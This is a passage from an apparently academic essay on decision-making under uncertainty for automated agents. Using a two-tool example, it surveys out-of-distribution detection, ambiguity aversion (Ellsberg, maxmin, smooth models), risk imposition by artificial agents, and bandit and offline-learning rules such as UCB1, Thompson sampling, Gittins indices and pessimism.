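In other cases the disaster does happen, but its effects keep it out of the record. This is *survivorship bias*. A list of today's investment funds, for example, leaves out those that collapsed. Suppose a tool succeeds 85% of the time, and nine in ten of its failures crash the machine before it can write to the log. For every 1,000 runs, the log will contain 850 successes and 15 failures, an apparent success rate of 98%. A million more runs would give the same figure. The operators would do better to compare runs started with runs logged, and to count the missing 135 as failures until they know otherwise.

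### Questions that more of the same data cannot answer

The vase in front of Plaut's coffee robot poses a harder problem than any of these tools. No vase appeared in the robot's training. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that its owner would mind if the vase broke, would be pleased, or wouldn't care. Bayes' theorem multiplies each probability by how well that possibility predicts the training data. All three predict it equally well, so each probability is still one third after ten cups of coffee or ten million.

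A full-size trial could show whether B can handle a live file, but breaking the vase would show the robot only that vases break. The robot lacks information about what its owner wants, and somebody has to supply it. A robot built on a language model would presumably start with a strong belief that people don't want their vases broken, but that belief would come from its training data, not from its record of making coffee.

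The designers could include vases in the training, as Plaut acknowledges, but not every object that might stand on a counter, and new ones keep appearing. He concludes that an agent should expect such gaps, try to notice them and ask for help.

### Noticing that the record does not apply

Many detection methods score how unfamiliar each new case looks and flag those above a threshold. For a neural network, the score often depends on how far the network's internal description of the case is from those of its training cases, or on how unsure the network is of its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither quantity measures whether a case is new. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them. It may also be unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat, even though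 it was trained on cats.

Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, so the network's internal representations of the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance-based detector for unfamiliar inputs scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Plaut and his colleagues tested established detectors in the video game CoinRun, some did no better than asking for help at random.

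If familiar and unfamiliar cases can look identical to the agent, no detector can separate them reliably, however well it is engineered. For example, an agent that sees only file sizes will not notice a new record format that leaves the sizes unchanged. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves several impossibility results of this kind, some of which hold even when the two sorts of case never overlap. The paper concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

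*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a somewhat more hopeful conclusion. It confirms that detection isn't always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, because any finite set of examples fits too many possible boundaries. But detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two groups. Suppose the operators know that every unfamiliar file differs in size by more than 5 megabytes from every familiar one. The agent can safely accept any file within 5 megabytes of a familiar file it has already seen, and the range of sizes it can accept grows as it sees more familiar files. This guarantee depends on knowing the minimum distance, which the agent can't learn from the familiar files alone.

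An agent may be able to compare whole batches of cases instead of judging them one by one. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes learners that receive old cases with known outcomes and new cases with unknown outcomes. The learner either rejects the new cases or accepts them and supplies a prediction rule that, with high probability, makes few errors on them. One version rejects the new cases if the averages, variances and similar statistics of their inputs differ too much from those of the old cases. It must usually accept when the inputs have not changed, but it may reject new cases even when the change is harmless.

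This guarantee is only as good as the best single rule that fits both the old cases and the new ones. If an update makes a tool fail on files that look just like the old ones, the inputs will pass the test, but the predictions may still be wrong. The test can also be slow. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of rule, the computing time must grow exponentially with the number of features, much faster than for ordinary learning.

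Nobody can detect a change in the outcomes themselves without observing some of them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines a few true outcomes with many predicted ones to keep a running lower bound on a system's error rate. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds what the system's normal error rate allows. This limits the chance of a false alarm without assuming anything about the kind of change.

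Designers can more easily prove a limit on a monitor's false alarms than prove that it will catch every harmful change, because they have plenty of data from normal conditions and little or none from the conditions they fear. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its monitor catches harmful changes, but the proof relies on assumptions about the change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) presents a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data, and reports false-alarm rates close to the theoretical limit. But its theorem about harmful changes relies on a condition that did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where the researchers estimated it.

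Monitoring outcomes suits version one, where the agent can tolerate a few failures while evidence accumulates. When C moves to the company with more hard batches, its failure rate rises from 2% to about 25%, so the first failure will come after about four nights on average. In version two that failure destroys a batch, and the operators still could not be sure anything had changed, because C used to fail on one batch in fifty before the move.

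## Decision rules that avoid ambiguity, and the case against them

Six clean runs leave B's success rate very uncertain, even if all six used live batches. At 95% confidence, the rate could be anywhere from 60.7% to 100%, whereas A's 400 runs put its rate close to 85%. The rule of succession averages over possible success rates to get 87.5% for B, which ranks B first. An agent could instead keep the whole range and give extra weight to its lower end. Economists have developed several rules that do this, but critics argue that a rational agent should not follow them.

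### Ellsberg's bets

Ellsberg's simpler case has two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A person chooses an urn, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it is the winning colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose Urn II both when the winning colour was red and when it was black.

No probabilities fit both choices. Someone who prefers Urn II for red must think the chance of red from Urn I is below one half, and someone who also prefers it for black must think the same about black. But every ball in Urn I is red or black, so the two chances must add up to one.

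The better-known case has a single urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. There are four bets:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer Bet 1 to Bet 2, which implies that they think red is more likely than black. But they also prefer Bet 4 to Bet 3, which implies that they think black is more likely than red. *Risk aversion*, a dislike of variable outcomes even when the odds are known, cannot explain this. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so people should want the better chance of winning, whatever the money is worth to them.

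These choices conflict with the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage showed that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if they gave each event a single probability and maximised *expected utility*, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Under one of these conditions, the *sure-thing principle*, if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that amount should not affect which bet a person prefers. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing on yellow, and bets 3 and 4 are the same two bets except that both pay $100 on yellow, so under the principle a person's preference should be the same in both pairs.

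Ellsberg was mainly interested in people who stuck to their choices after thinking the conflict through, and Savage himself was among them. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg observed that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. He also met a minority who deliberately preferred the unknown odds, an attitude that Machina and Siniscalchi call ambiguity loving.

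The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied with an example that adds a coin flip. Suppose one option gives Bet 1 on heads and Bet 4 on tails, and another gives Bet 2 on heads and Bet 3 on tails. Anyone with the usual preferences should want the first option, because it gives them the bet they prefer however the coin lands. But whatever the colour of the ball, each option wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other, so both have exactly a 50% chance of winning. Ellsberg answered that the coin changed the problem, and that even then he did not find Raiffa's preferences compelling.

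### Choosing with a range of probabilities

The best-known rule that allows Ellsberg's choices is *maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived from a weaker set of conditions than Savage's in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The agent holds a set C of probability distributions and values an option f at

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over all P in C.

Here u is the value of an outcome and E_P is the average under the distribution P. In the three-colour urn, the lowest chances of winning Bets 1 to 4 are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so a maxmin agent makes both usual choices. For the tools, A has a value of 0.85 and B has a value of 0.607, so the agent picks A.

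The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less extreme rule in 1951, which also counts the best case. If α is the weight on the worst case, an option is worth

α × worst + (1 − α) × best.

Setting α to 1 gives maxmin. B is worth 0.607α + (1 − α), which falls below 0.85 once α passes about 0.38. So the rule picks A even for an agent with α = 0.45, who leans towards the best case and would reverse both usual choices in the three-colour urn. This happens because the rule uses only the ends of B's range, whose midpoint is about 0.80. It doesn't account for the six clean runs, which make the upper part of the range more likely than the lower part.

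Ellsberg's own rule uses more of the evidence. It gives weight ρ to the best estimate and 1 − ρ to the worst case. If the best estimate for B is 0.875, the agent picks A unless ρ is above about 0.91.

The *smooth model* assigns a probability to every success rate in the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, value an option at

E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ].

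Each π is one possible set of odds, and μ describes how likely the agent thinks each one is. φ represents the agent's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as its input rises, a bad set of odds lowers an action's value more than an equally good set raises it, so the agent is ambiguity averse.

Suppose B's true rate is equally likely to be 70% or 100%, so its average matches A's 85%. With φ(x) = −e^(−kx), a larger k means more aversion to ambiguity. The agent values B like a tool with a known rate of 83.9% at k = 1 and 73.5% at k = 20. As k grows, this equivalent rate approaches 70%, the value maxmin assigns to B. If the agent instead starts from a uniform prior over B's rate and updates it on the six clean runs, it prefers B when k is below about 3.4 and A when k is higher.

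Klibanoff and colleagues regard the model's separation of belief (μ) from attitude (φ) as a key advantage. A designer could let new runs change μ without changing φ. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study a version in which the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true odds. That assumption fits B's success rate on live files, but not the coffee robot's uncertainty about whether its owner minds a broken vase.

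Over a longer period, ordinary risk aversion can look like ambiguity aversion. Suppose the agent must commit to one tool for 30 nights, and B's success rate is again equally likely to be 70% or 100%. Both tools average 4.5 failures, but A will usually fail two to seven times, while B will fail either never or about nine times. An agent that gives extra weight to avoiding bad months will choose A even if it treats unknown odds the same as known ones.

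An agent with no aversion to ambiguity can also be cautious because a failure would do serious harm. Suppose a success is worth 1 and leaving the records alone is worth 0, and that one agent uses B's average of 87.5% while another uses maxmin.

| Loss from a failure | Agent using the average | Maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs B | Runs A |
| 6 | Runs B | Leaves the records alone |
| 10 | Leaves the records alone | Leaves the records alone |

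In version two, where a failure permanently destroys a batch, the loss is probably well above 10. Both agents then abstain, so the choice between averaging and maxmin matters most when failures are serious but bearable.

### Reversed plans and refused information

Ambiguity-averse rules cause problems when information arrives in stages. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) make this their main objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, with examples based on Ellsberg's three-colour urn. If a winning bet is worth 10, a maxmin agent values Bet 4 (black or yellow) at 6.67 and Bet 3 (red or yellow) at 3.33 before the draw, so it plans to take Bet 4.

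Somebody draws a ball and truthfully announces that it is not yellow. The agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' theorem. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3, if the urn held 60 black balls, to 1, if it held none, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent now values a bet on red at 3.33 and a bet on black at nothing, so it wants to switch to Bet 3. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won, so the agent could have known beforehand that no announcement would make it prefer Bet 4.

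An agent that does not foresee the switch can lose money for certain. Suppose it can have Bet 3 for free, or pay a small fee to hear the announcement first and then choose between Bets 3 and 4. It pays the fee, planning to take Bet 4, but then takes Bet 3, which it could have had for free. An agent that does foresee the switch would pay up to 3.33 to commit to Bet 4 without hearing the announcement. If the colours were file formats and each bet were a tool that handles two of them, this agent would refuse to read a file's format label before choosing a tool.

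Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) worked out which sets of probabilities avoid such reversals. They call a set *rectangular* if, for any two members P and Q, it also contains the distribution that combines P's probabilities for the announcements with Q's probabilities after each announcement. The set for the urn isn't rectangular. If P is the distribution for an urn with no black balls, it gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3. If Q is the distribution for an urn with no yellow balls, it gives red a probability of 1/3 after "not yellow". Combining them gives red a probability of 1/9, but every distribution in the set gives red 1/3, because the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

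The agent could add all such combinations to its set. Its plans would then be consistent, but it would prefer Bet 3 to Bet 4 from the start and so give up one of the two choices that motivated the rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover any information an agent receives, including the kinds that cause reversals.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, replies that consistency concerns the events an agent expects and plans for, not events that a theorist adds to the problem. On this view the conflict disappears, and restrictions like Epstein and Schneider's have a principled basis. An agent would turn down free information only if accepting it compromised other information it had expected to get. This answer works well for a night agent that always sees the format label and can plan for it. It helps less when an unforeseen warning arrives,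 as may well happen with a tool that has run only six times.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff also propose keeping the original plan and discarding any probabilities that would overturn it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein respond with an example involving sunk costs. The agent can pay 3 beforehand to make yellow a winning colour. If it pays, it plans to bet on black if the ball turns out not to be yellow, and if it doesn't pay, it plans to bet on red. After the announcement "not yellow", the two situations differ only in money already spent. Yet to stick to its plan after paying, the agent must rule out every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, which it has no reason to do if it hasn't paid.

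When agents deal with one another, consistency may rule out ambiguity aversion more broadly. *On dynamic consistency in ambiguous games* (Ellis, 2018) considers players who at first differ only in their tastes and later learn their own type but not the others'. If they all keep to their plans and ignore outcomes that can no longer happen, they treat uncertainty about the others' types as expected-utility maximisers would.

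Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that economists have not shown ambiguity aversion to be a rational response to ambiguity, but he thinks ambiguity is real and an agent should respond to it. He starts from a cautious ranking, in which one option is better than another only if it is better under every reasonable probability. This ranking causes no reversals when the agent updates, but it does not settle which of the two tools is better, because B is better if its rate is above 85% and worse if it is below.

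Nehring would settle such cases by looking for a choice the agent can defend against every alternative. In his example, a man chooses between a secular life and many rival faiths. Compared with staying secular, he gains 19 if he adopts the true faith and loses 1 if he adopts a false one, so a faith is worth adopting only if it has at least a 5% chance of being true. If there are more than 20 faiths and the evidence for each is equal, they cannot all be that likely. Picking one anyway would give it more weight than the evidence supports, so he stays secular.

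An agent is in a similar position if it has thirty equally untested tools, at most one of which will bring a large benefit. The drawback is that its choice then depends on which other tools are on the list. Nehring accepts this, and calls ambiguity aversion "semi-rational" because it is what remains of robust choice if choices must be consistent across different lists.

### Reasons for the aversion and for the range

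In ordinary life, people who offer bets with unknown odds often know more than the person they are betting against, or can change the odds, so it is sensible to refuse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people carry this habit into experiments with urns that nobody can tamper with. A related view is that people's ambiguity aversion is a bias, and that much of what looks like it is really suspicion, risk aversion or a dislike of losses.

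Suspicion about the evidence, at least, doesn't require a rule that avoids ambiguity. If B's developer chose the six test files, an ordinary Bayesian would lower its estimate of B's odds of success, because developers tend to choose files that work.

In *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?*, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield challenges the claim that ambiguity aversion is sometimes desirable, which is the main practical reason offered for using sets of probabilities. Even if she is right, an agent could still report a range of probabilities to show people how thin a record is, while acting on an average.

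The range is also open to question, because the 60.7% figure comes from the convention of using 95% confidence, and other conventions give different ranges.

| Evidence about B | Lowest rate | Hurwicz agent picks A if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| Six live runs, 90% confidence | 0.681 | 0.47 |
| Six live runs, 95% confidence | 0.607 | 0.38 |
| Six live runs, 99% confidence | 0.464 | 0.28 |
| No information about live runs | 0 | 0.15 |

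A maxmin agent picks A in every row, but an agent with α = 0.3 changes its mind between the second row and the third. The last row is closest to B's actual position, since all six of its runs used small test files. (How quickly the range should narrow as live runs accumulate is a separate problem.)

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that if an agent's preferences meet their conditions and it isn't indifferent between all its options, those preferences determine exactly one set of probabilities. The set is therefore not arbitrary for an agent that already has preferences, but a designer building a new agent has no preferences to derive it from and must choose one.

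Single priors have much the same problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept in their *Rejoinder* that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable. The four priors tried earlier gave estimates for B from 0.75 to 0.93. If a designer uses those four as the set, a maxmin agent picks A, and a Hurwicz agent does so once α passes about 0.44. The choice of set is still arbitrary, but the designer at least has to state which assumptions the agent considered.

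### Whether avoiding ambiguity pays

One way to judge these rules is to let agents use them and add up their payoffs. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, simulated players who watch a coin of unknown bias. In each of 1,000 games, the coin is tossed five times and a player may bet on the fifth toss. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and not betting earns nothing. δ is random and the same for every player.

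If the chance of heads is p, a bet on heads earns p − δ on average and a bet on tails earns δ − p. A player with a single estimate of p will therefore bet unless that estimate equals δ. Suppose δ is 0.6, the true p is 0.7, and a maxmin player thinks p lies between 0.5 and 0.9. In the worst case, heads loses 0.1 on average and tails loses 0.3, so the player makes neither bet and misses the average gain of 0.1 from betting on heads.

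The benchmark player starts from a uniform prior, as Laplace did. In the group's earlier study, *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024), players who used sets of probabilities did worse than this benchmark. The more the probabilities in a player's initial set differed, the more slowly the player's beliefs approached the observed frequency and the worse the player did. No decision rule the researchers tried avoided the problem. In the later study, they tried updating with Dempster–Shafer theory, which always gives ranges at least as narrow as the earlier method does, but this didn't avoid the problem either.

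These results count against ambiguity aversion in version one, where the agent makes many small choices and can withstand losing some of them. The players also know that every toss comes from the same coin, so their records may be thin but are always representative. No single loss exceeds 1. The simulations therefore do not test whether a wide range protects an agent from a tool that fails on every live file or destroys what it touches.

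In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) report a more favourable result for some settings. They put agents with different decision rules, including expected-utility maximisers, maxmin agents and regret minimisers, on a grid and let natural selection favour those with higher payoffs. One regret rule measures how far each option's expected payoff falls short of the best option's across the range, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. It would also choose A, whose shortfall is at most 0.15, over B, whose shortfall could be 0.243.

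Agents with sets of probabilities did better in games with other agents than in decisions they made alone. They did especially well in games that rewarded coordination, where they could far outperform expected-utility maximisers. These results give little support to caution about B, because the night agent chooses alone and its tools have no strategy. The simulation also drew the sets at random, so it did not test how well an agent does when its set reflects an actual track record.

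### Whose attitude the agent should have

An artificial agent usually acts on somebody's behalf, so its designers must decide whose attitude to uncertainty it should follow. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the *moral proxy problem*. The agent could stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, or for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of choices at once. Thoma assumes that the agent knows the probabilities, so her argument concerns risk, not ambiguity.

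Thoma imagines an automated centre that can send its only rescue team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the certain rescue, and she considers that neither irrational nor immoral.

But the cautious policy looks hard to justify to a designer who sets the policy for 100 such cases. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma gets the same result for a self-driving car that can either accept a 0.3% chance of killing one person or change lanes and accept a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, the expected deaths are 300 for the first option and 200 for the second.

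The smaller the gamble's average advantage, the more cases it takes before the gamble is likely to have saved more people than the certain rescue. If the gamble has a 34% chance of saving three people, it saves an average of 1.02 people per case, compared with one for the certain rescue. After 100 cases, it has about a 46% chance of having saved fewer people than the certain rescue, and it would take around 27,000 cases to bring that chance below 1%.

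Thoma's argument also depends on the cases being independent, but copies of an agent that use B all share the same unknown success rate. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy for one night, and B's rate is again equally likely to be 70% or 100%. If all the copies use A, about 150 batches will fail. If they all use B, either none will fail or about 300 will. Adding more copies averages out the luck of individual runs, but not the uncertainty about B. The designer would do better to try B on a few copies first, if the companies running them can bear the losses. If B's true rate is 70%, ten runs would include at least one failure 97% of the time.

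Ambiguity aversion causes a further problem when copies of an agent decide separately. Suppose an agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 60%. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 cents on tails, and a second bet has the opposite payoffs. A maxmin agent declines either bet alone, because it could lose 6 cents on average, but accepts the two together, because they guarantee 10 cents. If two copies are each offered one of the bets, both decline, and their owner misses the guaranteed gain.

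The case for following the individual's attitude is that reasonable people have different attitudes to risk and may have to live with what their agent does. Thoma notes that this could mean adjustable risk settings, or a cautious default where the designer doesn't know what the user would want. She adds that the standard method of building agents, which maximises the expected value of a stated objective, already implicitly follows the designer's attitude. This affects who is responsible, because a user may fairly object to being blamed for a gamble that makes sense only across thousands of cases, and a designer may object to being blamed for extra deaths caused by users' caution.

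*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a Rethink Priorities report funded by OpenAI, examines three ways to match an agent to its user's attitude to risk: having it imitate the user's choices, giving it instructions, and training a model of the user's preferences. It argues that some methods of finding out people's risk attitudes are much more reliable than others. It also considers treating the agent as the user's proxy or as an off-the-shelf tool, and argues that developers have their own interests and duties, because a reckless agent can expose them to legal and moral liability.

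The designers would need to ask separate questions about attitudes to ambiguity. A database administrator who accepts A's known 15% failure rate has shown something about her attitude to risk, but not whether she would accept B if she thought its average failure rate was the same. To find out, the designers would have to ask her to choose a tool for a single night, either one with a known success rate of 85% or one whose success rate is equally likely to be 70% or 100%, with the same consequences if it fails.

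## Learning theory when mistakes can be repaired

Under maxmin and its rivals, the agent considers tonight's choice in isolation. In version one, the agent chooses again tomorrow and a failed run only has to be repeated, so it can run B partly to learn how good B is. This is a bandit problem, in which the agent aims for low regret compared with always running the better tool. Suppose again that B's six clean runs used live batches.

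A simple way to explore is to pick a tool at random on one night in twenty and run the tool with the better average on the rest. The agent then never gives up on a good tool because of early bad luck, but it also never stops experimenting. If B's true rate is 60%, each run of B adds 0.25 failures on average, and the total number of added failures grows in proportion to the number of nights.

### Upper confidence bounds

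An agent can do better by concentrating its trials where evidence is still thin. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, describe a rule of this kind called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound". Each night the agent gives every tool an index,

index = average so far + √(2 ln t / s),

and runs the tool with the highest one. Here t is the number of runs of all the tools together, and s is the number of runs of the tool in question. After 406 runs, the figures are:

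| Tool | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (400 runs) | 0.850 | 0.173 | 1.023 |
| B (6 runs) | 1.000 | 1.415 | 2.415 |

The agent runs B, mainly because it knows so little about it. Even if all six of B's runs had failed, B's index would be 1.415 and the agent would still run it. (No success rate can exceed 1, so the index serves only to rank the tools.)

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which puts an upper limit of e^(−2sa²) on the chance that the average of s runs falls short of the true rate by a or more. Substituting the bonus for a gives t⁻⁴, or about one in 27 billion after 406 runs, so the index almost never understates a tool's true rate.

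If B's true rate is 60% and its results stay close to that, each run of B lowers its average and shrinks its bonus. After about 73 more runs, B's index drops below A's and the agent goes back to A. Trying B causes about 18 extra failures. A's index then falls slightly with each run of A, while B's bonus grows slowly with ln t, so the agent tries B again from time to time, and a streak of bad luck cannot make it abandon a tool permanently.

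Auer and colleagues prove that the regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of nights. The agent runs the worse tool only if at least one of these is true:

- the better tool's average is below its true rate by more than its bonus;
- the worse tool's average is above its true rate by more than its bonus;
- the worse tool's bonus is more than half the true gap between the tools.

Bad luck with either tool's average is rare enough to add fewer than five expected runs of the worse tool, however long the agent continues. The bonus shrinks to half the gap once the worse tool has had 8 ln n / Δ² runs, where n is the total number of nights and Δ is the gap. With a gap of 0.25 and no records to start from, this limits the worse tool to about 1,180 runs in 10,000 nights and about 1,770, only 50% more, in a million.

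These are generous upper limits. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that no rule that does well on every problem can improve on logarithmic growth. But for the same two tools, their long-run formula gives a minimum of only about 50 runs in 10,000 nights. In simulations by Auer and colleagues, a variant of UCB1 that adjusts the bonus to how much a tool's results vary did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every case, though they could not prove a limit on its regret.

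### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a different method in 1933. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each tool's success rate, draws one rate at random from each distribution, and runs the tool with the higher draw. Its chance of picking a tool therefore equals the probability, given its current beliefs, that the tool is the better one.

With uniform priors, the distributions are Beta(341, 61) for A and Beta(7, 1) for B, and B's draw is higher about 68% of the time. If B then fails once, the agent's chance of picking it the next night drops to 35%, and after a second failure to 15%. If B instead succeeds ten more times in a row, the chance rises to about 94%. The agent explores less as it becomes more certain, without anyone setting an exploration bonus.

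Thompson sampling requires a prior. If the agent starts from the belief that similar tools succeed 60% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten runs, it picks B on only about one night in five. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, recount that academics largely ignored the method until recently, although Microsoft, Google Analytics and LinkedIn have used it. They had earlier proved that its average regret under the agent's own prior grows no faster than about √(KT log T), for K options and T rounds, which is reassuring only if that prior is reasonable.

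Thompson sampling also works when one action's outcome is evidence about another. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) covers many such problems, including recommending products and choosing routes. If A and B used the same code to read files, a failure of A on a new format would also lower the agent's estimate for B.

### How many nights are left

Neither UCB1 nor standard Thompson sampling accounts for how many choices the agent has left. Nothing the agent learns on the last night can help it later, so it should run the tool with the better estimate, but UCB1 would still give B its bonus.

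Suppose the agent thinks B is equally likely to be perfect or to succeed 60% of the time. B's average is then 80%, so A, at 85%, is better for a single night. But one failure would show that B is the 60% tool, and the agent could go back to A. If B is perfect, the agent gains 0.15 successes a night. If it isn't, the agent loses 0.25 a night until B fails, which takes about 2.5 runs on average. Over 30 nights, trying B gains about 1.9 successful runs on average.

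The *Gittins index* measures this. The idea, as *The Gittins Index* (2025) puts it, is to "compare each stochastic option with an equivalent deterministic option". For B, that means finding how high a tool's known success rate would have to be for the tool to be just as attractive as B, given that the agent may stop using B at any time.

| Nights left | B's index | Better choice tonight (A = 0.85) |
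|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | A |
| 2 | 0.822 | A |
| 3 | 0.842 | A |
| 4 | 0.859 | B |
| 10 | 0.920 | B |
| 30 | 0.969 | B |

The agent's beliefs about B are the same in every row. A less promising tool is worth trying only if there are more nights left to use it. If the agent thinks B has only a 20% chance of being perfect, a trial is worthwhile when at least 17 nights are left.

Comparing the index with a known rate gives the best possible policy when only one option is uncertain, which is nearly true here after A's 400 runs. Gittins proved in the 1970s that ranking several uncertain options by their indices is also optimal if there are infinitely many rounds and each counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains that the rule is not generally optimal when the number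 of rounds is fixed, but is still a good approximation. He proves that its regret has the same logarithmic form as UCB's, and finds in simulations that it competes well with the leading methods. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) explains that an option's index for a fixed number of rounds depends only on the current beliefs about that option and the time remaining.

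### One record shared by many copies

A company that runs many copies of an agent can use one copy's trial to inform all the others. Suppose 100 copies have two nights left and the same beliefs about B. If each learned only from its own runs, each should run A. If they share a record, ten copies can run B tonight and lose, on average, half a successful run in total. If all ten succeed, all 100 switch tomorrow, which gains about 7.4 successful runs on average. The trial is worthwhile because 100 runs will benefit from it, even though each copy has only one night left to use what it learns.

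A wrong lesson spreads in the same way. Suppose B succeeds 95% of the time, but the copies assume that it succeeds either always or 60% of the time, and so stop using it permanently after any failure. The ten trials have a 40% chance of including at least one failure. All 100 copies would then stay with A and have, on average, ten more failures every night than they would with B. A single agent making the same mistake would have one extra failure every ten nights. Wrongly switching to B could cause many failures at once. If the ten trials all happened to use small batches and B fails on every large one, a company whose other batches are all large could have 100 failures the next night instead of 15.

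In version one, the copies can repair such mistakes if they keep trying the tool they rejected. Separate records would also give some protection, because not every copy would have the same bad luck, but each copy would have to run its own trials.

### When the agent may not gather more data

Suppose instead that the agent must choose a tool based on the existing log, and nobody will revise the choice afterwards. Nobody could then use anything learned from a failure of B. Researchers call this *offline* learning, and much of the work on it concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

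Ranking actions by their average reward is dangerous here. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best action always yields a reward of 0.5, and every other action yields 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. If the log contains ten of the poorer actions, each tried once, there is a 94% chance that at least one has a perfect average and so ranks above the best action. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this a spurious correlation. It is another case of the optimizer's curse, and it is worst for the actions with the fewest trials.

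The pessimistic remedy keeps the idea of a bonus but, as Jin and colleagues put it, flips the sign. In the version by Rashidinejad and colleagues, the agent ranks each action by

lower bound = average − √( ln(2K/δ) / (2s) ),

where K is the number of actions and δ is the chance of error the designer accepts. With δ = 0.05, A scores 0.85 − 0.07 = 0.78 and B scores 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, so the agent picks A. An action with no trials at all scores −1. This is the maxmin rule applied to a range that narrows as runs accumulate.

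A short chain of inequalities shows what the rule guarantees. If every true rate lies within its penalty of the average, then

true rate of the chosen tool ≥ its lower bound ≥ the best tool's lower bound ≥ the best tool's true rate − 2 × the best tool's penalty.

The loss therefore depends on how well the log covers the best tool, and poor coverage of the others does not increase it. The agent loses at most 0.15 per run if A is better, but the limit is 1.21 if B is better, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1. Jin and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for tasks with many steps. They also show that, for one class of these tasks, no method can have a much smaller worst-case loss, apart from factors that depend on the task's length and complexity.

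Other rules sometimes make better use of a log than pessimism does. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action makes up more than half of the entries, an agent can pick the most frequent action, and its expected loss will shrink exponentially as the log grows. The guaranteed bound on the lower-bound rule's loss shrinks only as one over the square root of the log's length. When the best action makes up less than half of the log, however, the most-frequent rule can fail completely. This rule would also select A, but for a questionable reason. A's 400 entries are good evidence of quality if earlier operators chose it because it worked, but very weak evidence if it was the only tool installed.

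### The dispute over whether pessimism is optimal

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge the claim that pessimism is the optimal choice for fixed data. They study every rule that ranks actions by

average + α/√s.

A positive α makes the rule optimistic, a negative α makes it pessimistic, and an α of zero gives the plain average. A rule is *minimax optimal* if no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss. Xiao and colleagues prove that the rule is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor for any α within a suitable range, whether positive or negative.

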